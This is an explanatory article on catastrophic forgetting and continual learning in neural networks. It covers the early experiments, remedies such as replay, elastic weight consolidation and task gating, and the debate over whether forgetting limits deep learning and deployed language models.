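# Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning as a limit on neural networks, before and after scaling

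## What continual learning is and which claims about it are at issue

Continual learning is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Humans can do this; a pianist who takes up the violin, for example, can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, have much more trouble. When developers train a network on one task and then another, its performance on the first can collapse early in the new training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Before 2020, many of them took it as a sign that deep learning (the training of large, many-layered networks) could not lead to general AI without new ideas.

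*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the kind of data changes over time, and "incrementally" means that new knowledge adds to the old instead of overwriting it. The definition does not specify where the knowledge must be stored. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) describes a language model that never changes internally but revises a collection of written prompts and skills after each batch of examples. This also counts as continual learning, provided the system as a whole gets better and stays better. When a system already in use learns this way from its own work and the feedback it gets, as a new employee would, people usually call it learning on the job.

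### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, which hold everything the network has learned. A single weight usually affects a great many answers, so the network doesn't store each fact in its own separate place.

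The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones. Training lowers it by gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out the slope, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. Computing the loss over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so developers use a small batch of examples each time.

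Ordinary training shuffles its data because each step is computed to lower the loss on the current batch, without taking other examples into account. If each batch is drawn at random from the whole dataset, a step that improves performance on the batch will, on average, improve it on the rest of the data too. If the data are sorted by subject, each step is based only on the current subject and may undo the effect of earlier steps.

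A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 0. Task A asks for an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally and settles at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1. Task B asks for an output of 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The second weight doesn't affect that output, so training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2. The weights w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 would satisfy both tasks, and training on the two examples in alternation reaches them.

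The same holds for networks of realistic size. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

### The life of a language model

A large language model goes through several kinds of training before anyone uses it. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gives to the token x at position t, given all earlier tokens. The loss at each position is the negative of this log-probability, so it is about 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5,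 and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on the form.

A pretrained model has absorbed a lot of information but does not reliably follow users' instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data, in this case pairs of instructions and good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this stage to bring the model closer to human preferences and to strengthen skills such as mathematics and using software tools.

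The stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the published training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous. Its developers fine-tuned it on a small set of worked reasoning examples, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on the best outputs from that run, and then applied reinforcement learning once more. Language model developers therefore already train in sequence, on data that differ greatly from stage to stage. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that such pipelines would not work if large models suffered badly from forgetting.

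Learning in the weights stops when a model is released. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe this pattern of training followed by use with frozen weights as nearly universal in deep learning. One result is that a model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a cutoff of June 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed language models as "largely static".

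*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes further rounds of pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment as an increasingly common way to keep models up to date after deployment. But these rounds happen on the developer's schedule and use data the developer has assembled. The model's weights don't change while customers use it.

The context window does change during use. It is the text that the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Its contents can alter the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the weights, an effect called in-context learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a language model, passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them himself and showed it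 the result, after which it could make good suggestions for the next one. This improvement was lost when the session ended. Scaffolding, the software around a model, can reduce the loss by saving notes and putting them into the next session's context window, and several chat products now do this.

### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and frozen weights

A system that fails at something it "should have learned" may have one of several faults, and popular discussion often runs them together.

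A network may fail at a task because it has forgotten it, meaning that it could once do the task but further training changed its weights and now it cannot. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0, for play no better than random, to 1, for human level or above. With plain gradient descent, the network could never play more than one game at a time, and its total score over all ten games stayed below 1.

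The network may instead have lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In this case earlier training impairs later learning, which is the reverse of forgetting. Dohare and colleagues isolated the effect by training networks on thousands of small image tasks, each of which required telling apart a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses. They tested a network only on the pair it had just trained on, so forgetting could not affect the score. Early on, the networks reached up to 88% correct. By the 2,000th task they did no better than a simple linear model, although the tasks had become no harder.

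Language models also lose plasticity, but more mildly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding the table that encodes the vocabulary). They trained each model on English, Chinese, French and five other languages, one at a time, in repeated rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy. The rounds helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, the smallest right after the first round and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. They fitted a curve to these results and estimated that the slowdown would begin at around 9 trillion training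 tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, though that is an extrapolation to more than twenty times the size of their largest model.

The remaining possibility is that nobody is training the network. A chatbot with frozen weights that has no trace of last week's conversation has not forgotten it in the technical sense, because the conversation was never used to update the weights. It has not necessarily lost plasticity either, since it might still learn well if its developer resumed training.

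Two measurements help to distinguish these. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* defines plasticity as the gain on the current task from an update, and stability as the average change on earlier tasks. Suppose an update raises the score on a new task from 20 to 85 while the average on old tasks drops from 90 to 40. Plasticity is then +65 and stability is −50, which indicates forgetting. A network that has lost plasticity scores near zero on the first measure even after a full course of training. Frozen weights on their own score exactly zero on both, so they show no forgetting but also no learning. *From Weights to Features* (2026) warns that low forgetting alone does not amount to successful continual learning, because a method can protect old knowledge so strictly that the network learns nothing new.

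Researchers call the tension between retaining old knowledge and learning new things the stability–plasticity dilemma. A good continual learner has to balance the two, and Van de Ven and colleagues say it should also adapt quickly, cope with raw and noisy data, work without being told which task it is facing, and limit its use of memory and computing. They also want old learning to speed up new learning, as knowing the piano helps someone learn the violin. Lampinen thinks current language models are weakest at this last ability.

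### Three claims

The debate about forgetting as a limit on neural networks contains three separate claims.

1. Training a network on tasks in sequence erases what it learned earlier.
2. Networks cannot be made to learn in sequence without such loss.
3. Systems with this defect cannot become general AI, or cannot transform the economy.

The first claim has been tested experimentally since 1989. The open questions are how much a given network loses, how fast, and whether "erases" is the right word. Lampinen cites work in which a network fails at an old task even though its inner layers still carry most of the relevant information, so retraining only the output layer restores the skill.

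The second claim is one of impossibility, so a single working method would refute it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported in 2016 that many people thought forgetting was an inevitable feature of neural networks, and offered their own method as evidence to the contrary. But the claim needs careful wording, because crude ways around forgetting have always existed. A developer can give every task its own network, or retrain one network on all the old and new data together. Companies often do the latter from scratch, at great expense. Storing and repeating old examples also works, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the amount stored must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The interesting version of the claim is therefore that one network cannot learn a long series of things with limited access to old data and at a tolerable cost.

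On the third claim, Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that general intelligence requires an agent to learn and remember many different tasks, and called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier" to it. Patel made a version of the claim about employment in 2025. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because models could do many parts of a job but could not build up the context that makes an employee useful. Lampinen considers continual learning important but doubts that any particular goal requires it, since language models have produced new mathematical insights even though a mathematician may pick up a new field more efficiently than they do.

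The meaning of "defect" in this claim changed between 2016, when Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote about networks that lose old skills when trained on new tasks, and 2025, when Patel wrote about models that receive no training from their work. For example, an office manager tells an AI assistant on Monday that the firm's invoices must carry the client's order number at the top. The assistant corrects the invoice and gets the rest of that day's invoices right. When the manager opens a new session on Tuesday, the assistant leaves the order number out again, because the model was not trained on Monday's correction.

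The third claim could hold even if the second is false. No new training overwrote Monday's lesson, which was only in the context window and was lost when the session closed. Suppose some laboratory has a method that adds any lesson to a network's weights without losing old ones. The assistant will still get Tuesday's invoice wrong until the company behind it applies the method to Monday's correction, and to the corrections of every other customer, without mixing them up. Lampinen names the expense and technical difficulty of updating a model often, or differently for different users, as practical obstacles of this kind. An assistant that needs the same correction every morning cannot take over the job, however well its network could learn in principle.

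The third claim could fail even if the second were true, because a saved note reading "order number at the top" would fix Tuesday's invoice without changing the weights. It is harder to say whether notes would suffice for a whole job. That instruction fits in a line of text, but Patel found that his coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked hard for, because the summary of their session had left out the reason for the improvement.

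## How training on a new task overwrites an old one, and the early remedies

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They began with the 17 "ones" facts, which are the sums of two digits from 1 to 9 in which at least one digit is a 1. Once the network answered all of them correctly, they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five trials on the twos, the share of ones facts the network answered correctly fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by 15. Early in the new training, the network did badly even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

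Researchers knew that new training would disturb old learning to some degree, but the size of the effect surprised them. Some began to suspect that it reflected a fundamental limit of such networks.

McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people, using a memory experiment from 1959 (described in McLaren's *APECS*, 1993). Volunteers learned eight pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". They then learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives, until they got more than 90% of it right. When tested again on the first list, they still recalled about half. The network had an extra input to signal which list was meant, but it lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single item on the second right. Given "dax" and the signal for the first list, it produced "keen", the partner from the second list. Yet a network trained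 on the two lists in alternation reached 100% on both.

The two psychologists tried several fixes, but none helped enough. They changed the number of hidden units (the units between a network's input and its output) and the size of the training steps, trained longer on the first list, and froze some of the weights.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a different kind of test, in which networks trained on items one after another had to tell those items from new ones. Adding hidden units did not reduce the interference. Larger networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, but they still lost a great deal. Further training could also make a network worse at telling old items from new, whereas people get better at this with study. Ratcliff's networks were tiny by later standards, so his results don't show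 what happens at much larger sizes.

These early tests used a strict measure, counting a pattern as forgotten if any output was more than 0.5 away from the correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network that had forgotten everything by the strict measure could often relearn it very quickly. According to French's review, later work found cases where the forgetting was more severe.

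### Why training on B changes the answer to A

We can work out exactly how overwriting happens by giving new tasks to the two-weight network from the previous section, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss is half the squared error, ½(output − target)². Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), leaving w₂ unchanged because the second input is 0.

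Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0, but the network currently outputs 1. Because the two inputs are equal, the error has the same slope with respect to each weight, and training lowers both weights equally until they sum to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The output on task A has now dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but gradient descent on B alone doesn't reach them because it moves the weights to the nearest setting that solves B, regardless of the effect on A.

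A single training step shows what determines the damage. Write e for the error on B, meaning the output minus the target, and η for the step size. One step changes the weights by −η·e·x_B, where x_B is B's input. The output on A therefore changes by

−η · e · (x_A · x_B).

The expression in brackets is the inner product of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on B moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1) and the output on A falls by 0.1, which matches the formula. If B's input were (0, 1), the inner product would be 0, and training on B could not change the output on A.

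This overlap isn't always harmful. If the outputs on A and B were both too low, a step on B would raise both, so the network would also get better at A. The term that produces interference also produces generalisation, which is the reason for using shared weights.

In a network with many layers, the inputs give way to lists of slopes. Let ∇f(x) be the list showing how much the output on x would change if each weight rose slightly. For a small step on B, the output on A changes by about −η · e · (∇f(x_A) · ∇f(x_B)). In the two-weight network ∇f(x) is simply x, which gives back the earlier formula. The same calculation for the losses is

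change in L_A ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

Training on B helps A when the inner product of the two gradients is positive and harms A when it is negative. A network that has just learned A is at a minimum of A's loss, where ∇L_A is zero, so the first small step on B barely raises that loss. After that step, reducing A's loss would mean moving the weights back, while training on B moves them further away. In the example, the weights (0.9, −0.1) give a gradient of (−0.1, 0) for A and (0.8, 0.8) for B, with an inner product of −0.08. Every further step on B now raises the loss on A.

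These formulas are approximations for small steps, and a real network's slopes change as its weights move. French's review describes "weight cliffs", places where even a short move ruins earlier learning. His evidence is indirect and comes from a study by Kolen and Pollack, in which tiny changes to a very small network's starting weights greatly altered how long it took to train.

### Reducing the overlap

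The earliest remedies tried to shrink the inner product. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argued that forgetting results directly from overlap between the hidden-unit patterns that different inputs produce. The slope for a weight leading from a hidden unit to an output is the unit's activation (the number it passes on) multiplied by the error at that output. If two inputs strongly activate the same hidden units, training on one will therefore move the weights that the other depends on.

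French measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. He reduced overlap by "sharpening" the activations. At each training step, his program slightly raised the activations of the most active hidden units and slightly lowered the rest, then adjusted the incoming weights to match. Over time, each input came to be represented by a few very active units.

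To test this, French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. An ordinary network took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut the average to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. With three it rose to 175, and with four the benefit almost disappeared. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the true averages may be higher. Even the best version had to relearn the association, so sharpening reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it.

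French expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalise, and he reported in his 1999 review that work on sparse patterns of this kind did find poorer generalisation. A look-up table is the extreme case. It stores every item separately and so never suffers interference, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the table.

McLaren instead gave each hidden unit its own learning rate. His method selected one or a few units to carry each new association, then cut the learning rate on their outgoing weights almost to zero, so later training could hardly change them. On the word-list problem, shortened to two pairs per list, his network learned both lists in sequence and still gave the best-matching answer every time. More than twenty years later, researchers returned to the idea of slowing learning on important weights and applied it on a much larger scale.

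A third result from 1993 drew less attention at the time. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain, presumably because new items then resembled the earlier training data.

### Replay

Replay, which early papers called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the training on new ones. In the two-weight network, this amounts to alternating between tasks A and B.

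After the first round the weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the output on A is 0.5. Retraining on A changes only w₁, which returns to 1, giving (1, −0.5). The output on B is now 0.5 instead of 0, and training on B lowers both weights by 0.25, to (0.75, −0.75). The next round gives (1, −0.75) after A and (0.875, −0.875) after B. The output on A at the end of each round is thus 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The error on A halves each round, and the weights approach (1, −1), the solution that training on B alone could not reach.

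The speed depends on how much the tasks overlap. If B's input were (1, 0.1), almost the same as A's, the error would shrink by only about 1% per round. Networks have the most trouble when a new input closely resembles an old one but needs a very different answer.

Developers usually mix old and new examples in the same batch instead of training on one task at a time. Each step then follows the average of the two tasks' gradients, so training cannot keep lowering the loss on B while the loss on A rises without limit. French's review reports that every scheme researchers had tried for choosing which old items to mix in reduced forgetting.

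Rats may also need interleaved training to retain an old lesson. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds after it, and then 40 seconds again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8. French considered complete forgetting a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. Rats that had learned both intervals on a mixed schedule could later switch between them quickly.

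Humans do not seem to relearn everything they know whenever they learn something new. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that this is because the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to train the neocortex, which learns slowly and so can fit new knowledge in with old. Artificial networks had no such second store unless somebody built one, and many researchers considered keeping old data indefinitely a poor substitute.

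### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted a method that needed no old data during new training. Their elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores the weights that solved the old task, along with an estimate of how important each one was, and penalises changes to the important ones. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the old task. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more.

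Fᵢ is a quantity from statistics called the Fisher information. To compute it exactly, take an input x from task A and consider the answers y that the trained network itself considers possible. For each answer, find the slope of log P(y | x) with respect to weight i and square it. Then average over the answers, weighted by their probability, and over the inputs:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log P(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ*.

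Near a minimum, F also approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. A weight that can change without affecting the network's predictions on A has an F of zero.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. After training on A, a probability distribution over the weights contains everything learned from A's data about which values are good. In principle, a learner could start B from that distribution and discard A's data without losing anything. The true distribution is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it by a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*ᵢ, with a width set by Fᵢ. They also argued that a large network has many weight settings that solve any given task, so one that solves B probably lies close to the one found for A.

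In the two-weight network, the curvature of the loss along each weight is the square of the corresponding input. Task A's input is (1, 0), so F = (1, 0). Training on B now minimises ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². Both terms are zero at (1, −1), so EWC finds the joint solution for any positive λ. The penalty keeps w₁ at 1, so the solution changes only w₂, which A never used.

A penalty that protects both weights equally would do worse. With λ = 1, it gives weights of (0.67, −0.33) and outputs of 0.67 on A and 0.33 on B, both wrong.

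EWC fails if the tasks are slightly different. Let A have the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Training from zero solves it at (0.5, 0.5), and F is now (1, 1). Let B have the input (1, 0) and the target 1. The weights (1, 0) would solve both tasks. With λ = 1, EWC minimises

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²,

which gives w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ = 0.5. The output is 1.25 on A and 0.75 on B, where both should be 1. Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other. The two errors add up to 0.5 whatever its value.

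Task A only requires that the two weights sum to 1, so w₂ could safely fall by as much as w₁ rises. But F has only one entry per weight, so it can't record that two weights can trade off against each other. A full table of curvatures, with an entry for every pair of weights, would solve the example exactly, but for a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries. EWC uses only one entry per weight, so the memory and computation it needs grow in proportion to the number of weights, which made the method practical for deep networks.

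Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task used the same images but scrambled their pixels in a new fixed order, so the network had to learn to read the digits again for each task. With plain gradient descent, performance on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of scramblings with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on no more than two. The similarity between the F values for different tasks suggested that the network was using different weights near the input, where the scramblings differed, and sharing weights near the output, where the answers were the same.

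On the ten Atari games, agents with EWC learned to play several instead of just one, but they still scored lower than ten separate networks would have. They also had help besides EWC. Each agent kept a short-term store of recent experience for each game, which it replayed while learning that game, and had a few weights reserved for each game. A separate component identified which game was on the screen. Giving the agent the game's identity directly instead improved the score only slightly.

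"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" investigated why EWC fell short by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high F did less damage than noise spread evenly, so F did identify important weights. But noise confined to directions that F rated as irrelevant should have done no damage, and it did as much as the noise that mostly spared high-F weights. The paper concluded that EWC was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. F describes the network at one setting of its weights, and a weight that doesn't matter there may matter after others have changed.

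### Giving each task its own weights

A more direct way to protect old learning is never to train the same weights on more than one task. In the two-weight network, A could keep the weights (1, 0) while B gets a new pair, which would start at (0, 0) and already give the right answer for B. Training one pair can't change the other. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) point out in *Three types of incremental learning* that there is no forgetting when each task has its own network. The difficulty is then to share what the tasks have in common, so that learning one helps with another and the total size stays manageable.

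Many methods therefore separate only part of the network. A common one gives each task its own output units and shares the rest. Another, context-dependent gating, switches off a different random selection of hidden units for each task. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, tested gating on a series of five simple digit tasks, and it kept average accuracy at 99.1%.

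On longer series of tasks, gating works best when combined with a penalty. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) cites a study that trained networks on 100 pixel scramblings. Gating alone gave an average accuracy of about 61%, and a version of EWC about 70%. Synaptic intelligence, a related penalty that estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards, gave about 82%. Gating and synaptic intelligence together reached about 95%.

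That comparison was not quite fair, because the gated network needed a label identifying each test image's scrambling. All methods with task-specific weights need such a label. Without one, the two-weight system can't select between A's weights, which output 1 for the input (1, 1), and B's, which output 0.

### When nobody names the task

By the late 2010s, some groups reported near-perfect retention with EWC and similar methods, while others reported almost total failure, sometimes on the same images. Van de Ven and Tolias traced much of this disagreement to what the network had to do at test time. They distinguished three cases, which the 2022 paper treats as basic types of continual learning.

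- In task-incremental learning, the system always knows which task it faces, as a person knows whether they are holding a violin or sitting at a piano.
- In domain-incremental learning, nobody names the task, but the possible answers stay the same and only the circumstances change. An example is learning to drive in sun and then in snow.
- In class-incremental learning, each stage brings new categories, and the system must eventually choose among all of them. After learning cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, it has to be able to tell a cat from a cow.

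In the task-incremental case, the system must learn to map an input x and the task c it comes from to y, the answer within that task. In the domain-incremental case, it must map x alone to y. In the class-incremental case, it must map x to both c and y, which van de Ven and colleagues note can be split into solving each task and identifying the task an input belongs to.

Van de Ven and Tolias used the same images of handwritten digits for all three tests. They divided the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained networks on one pair at a time. In the task-incremental test, the network was given the pair an image came from and had to choose between its two digits. In the domain-incremental test, it had to identify whether the image showed the first or second digit of its pair, which meant distinguishing even digits from odd. In the class-incremental test, it had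 to identify the digit itself. They repeated each experiment 20 times and measured average accuracy over all five pairs at the end of training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
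| Training on all data so far | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

EWC removed nearly all the forgetting when the network was told which pair the digit came from, but made no difference when the network had to identify the digit without being told the pair. A network scores 20% if it recognises 8 and 9, the last pair, and labels every other digit as an 8 or a 9.

The choice of λ does not explain the failure, because Van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of values than was usual and chose some that were several orders of magnitude larger. This may be why EWC did well in their task-incremental test when other groups had found that it performed poorly even on that kind of test.

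*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) uses an example to show why protecting old learning is not enough. A network first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. A penalty on weight changes can preserve the first skill perfectly, but it does not teach the network to tell a white cat from a white dog. Neither task required that distinction, and the second included no cats to compare with the dogs. Replay presents old and new categories together, so the network can learn to distinguish them.

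These results are consistent with those of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Their scrambled-digit test kept the same ten possible answers, which makes it domain-incremental, and in their Atari experiments the agent could usually identify the game from the screen. When Van de Ven and Tolias ran the digit test with ten scramblings, EWC reached 94.3% accuracy, against 78.5% for plain training. When the network had to identify the scrambling as well as the digit, EWC dropped to 25.0%, while replay of generated images scored 92.2%.

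How much the failure matters depends on how the network is used. An agent that plays different games rarely has to choose between answers from two of them. For object recognition, the class-incremental test is closer to what people would expect, since a system that has learned about cats and cows should be able to tell them apart.

### Storing old examples or generating them

Replay did well in all of these tests, so the objections to it matter more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of old data keeps growing. Privacy or safety concerns may also make it impossible to keep the data, as with medical records. And retraining on everything a network has learned each time it learns something new seems wasteful.

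Storing only a fixed number of old images answers part of the first objection. iCaRL does this and replays the stored images during training. It also classifies each new image by comparing it with the average of the stored images in each category. Van de Ven and Tolias let it store 2,000 images, about 3% of the 60,000 in the training set, and it reached 94.6% accuracy on the class-incremental digit test. But because the limit is fixed, each new category leaves room for fewer images of the old ones.

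The other remedy is to generate substitutes for the old examples. Anthony Robins proposed a simple version in 1995. After training a network, he fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. He then mixed these input-output pairs, called "pseudopatterns", into the next round of training in place of the lost data. According to French's review, this greatly reduced forgetting, though less than real examples would have.

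The two-weight network shows one reason for the shortfall. After task A, its weights are (1, 0), so the random input (0, 1) produces an output of 0. Replaying that pair holds w₂ at 0, but solving both tasks requires w₂ = −1. Replaying random inputs can therefore interfere with new learning by preserving outputs that no task requires. Replayed inputs that resembled A's real input, (1, 0), would leave w₂ free to change.

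Later researchers therefore trained a second network, called a generative model, to produce inputs like those the main network had trained on, so they didn't have to keep the original data. At each new stage, the generative model produces imitation images and the old version of the main network labels them. Both networks then train on a mixture of the imitations and the new data. Critics objected that this only moves the forgetting to a different network, because the generative model also learns in sequence.

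In their 2020 paper, van de Ven and colleagues tested how many generated images replay needed and how good they had to be. On the digit tasks, one generated image for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay in the class-incremental test. When they shrank the generative model's hidden layers to ten units, the images became very poor, but accuracy fell only moderately. They thought this was probably because keeping a skill takes far less training than acquiring one. To check, they reset the main network's weights before each new task, so it had to relearn the old digits from the replayed images alone. A few images or poor ones were then no longer enough.

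The number of images replayed at each step stayed the same however many tasks had come before, so the work per step did not grow. This also weakens the objection about wasted training.

Basic generated replay worked poorly on harder problems. Its accuracy dropped quickly after about 15 pixel scramblings. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it failed even when the network was given the group of ten categories an image belonged to. EWC prevented nearly all forgetting on that test. When the network had to choose among all 100 categories, both methods did badly, and only methods that stored real photographs had given acceptable results.

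Van de Ven and colleagues responded by replaying the network's internal activity patterns instead of images. Feedback connections within the main network generated these patterns, so the method needed neither a separate generative model nor realistic pictures. The modified method overtook synaptic intelligence on 100 scramblings, and in the class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 it gave the best results then available without stored data.

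## What researchers before 2020 said forgetting meant for deep learning

Researchers who studied forgetting before 2020 mostly agreed on what happened in their experiments but disagreed about what it meant. They mostly attributed the most pessimistic view, that neural networks could never learn tasks in sequence, to other people.

### Whether the defect could be repaired

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* compares the results of 1989 and 1990 with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's well-known 1969 proof that the perceptron, a simple early neural network, could not compute certain functions. In it, French wrote that McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff had suggested there "might be" a similar limit on networks that keep everything in one shared set of weights. The comparison is generous to the later work, which relied on experiments with particular networks trained on particular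 lists rather than a mathematical proof. One question the experiments raised for French was whether every network with shared weights must forget this way.

Some researchers had already argued that neural networks need not forget catastrophically. In 1990 Kortge blamed the learning rule instead of the network. His networks learned to reproduce their inputs, so the difference between input and output showed which parts of a pattern were new. His rule changed weights more where that difference was large, which reduced forgetting. Supporters of adaptive resonance theory, a rival design that assigns unfamiliar inputs to unused units, blamed forgetting on multiplying activations by weights. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut had given each connection two weights, one that changed and decayed quickly and one that did both slowly. French thought this could protect old patterns when a network learned one or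 two new ones, but doubted that it could do much more.

French also set a testable standard, "true sequential learning", in which a network learns one pattern after another without replaying the earlier ones, and forgets them only gradually. He reported that two models had produced gradual forgetting, one of them his own from 1997. Each used a pair of networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage, which trained each other on pseudopatterns, the self-generated examples that Robins had introduced. French concluded that two interacting networks were one possible solution, though it was far from obvious that they were the only one. These were small models of human memory, and he made no claim about general AI.

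The claim that forgetting was inevitable resurfaced in 2016, when Kirkpatrick and colleagues rejected it without saying who held it. *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, DeepMind's public account of the same work, also reports without attribution the view that forgetting is "one of the fundamental limitations of neural networks", and ends by calling forgetting "not an insurmountable challenge".

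Numenta, a company founded by the inventor and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, came closer to arguing that ordinary deep learning was the wrong kind of system. In Ciencia en Canoa's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), Hawkins gives six principles for a brain-like processor, and the first is "on-line learning from streaming data". His colleague Subutai Ahmad applied this principle to deep learning in Numenta's 2019 podcast *Subutai Ahmad on Applying HTM Ideas to Deep Learning*, calling deep learning systems "static and rigid" because developers train them once and then stop. He and the host thought retraining at intervals did not address the underlying problem.

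Ahmad's remedy was a more extreme form of French's sparse patterns. In the brain's neocortex, he said, fewer than 2% of neurons are usually active at once. In a layer of 10,000 units, two unrelated patterns that each activate a random 2% share on average 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 units. If each activates a random half, they share 2,500 on average. Ahmad also wanted artificial neurons to have many separate branches, as real neurons do, so that learning a pattern would change only one branch.

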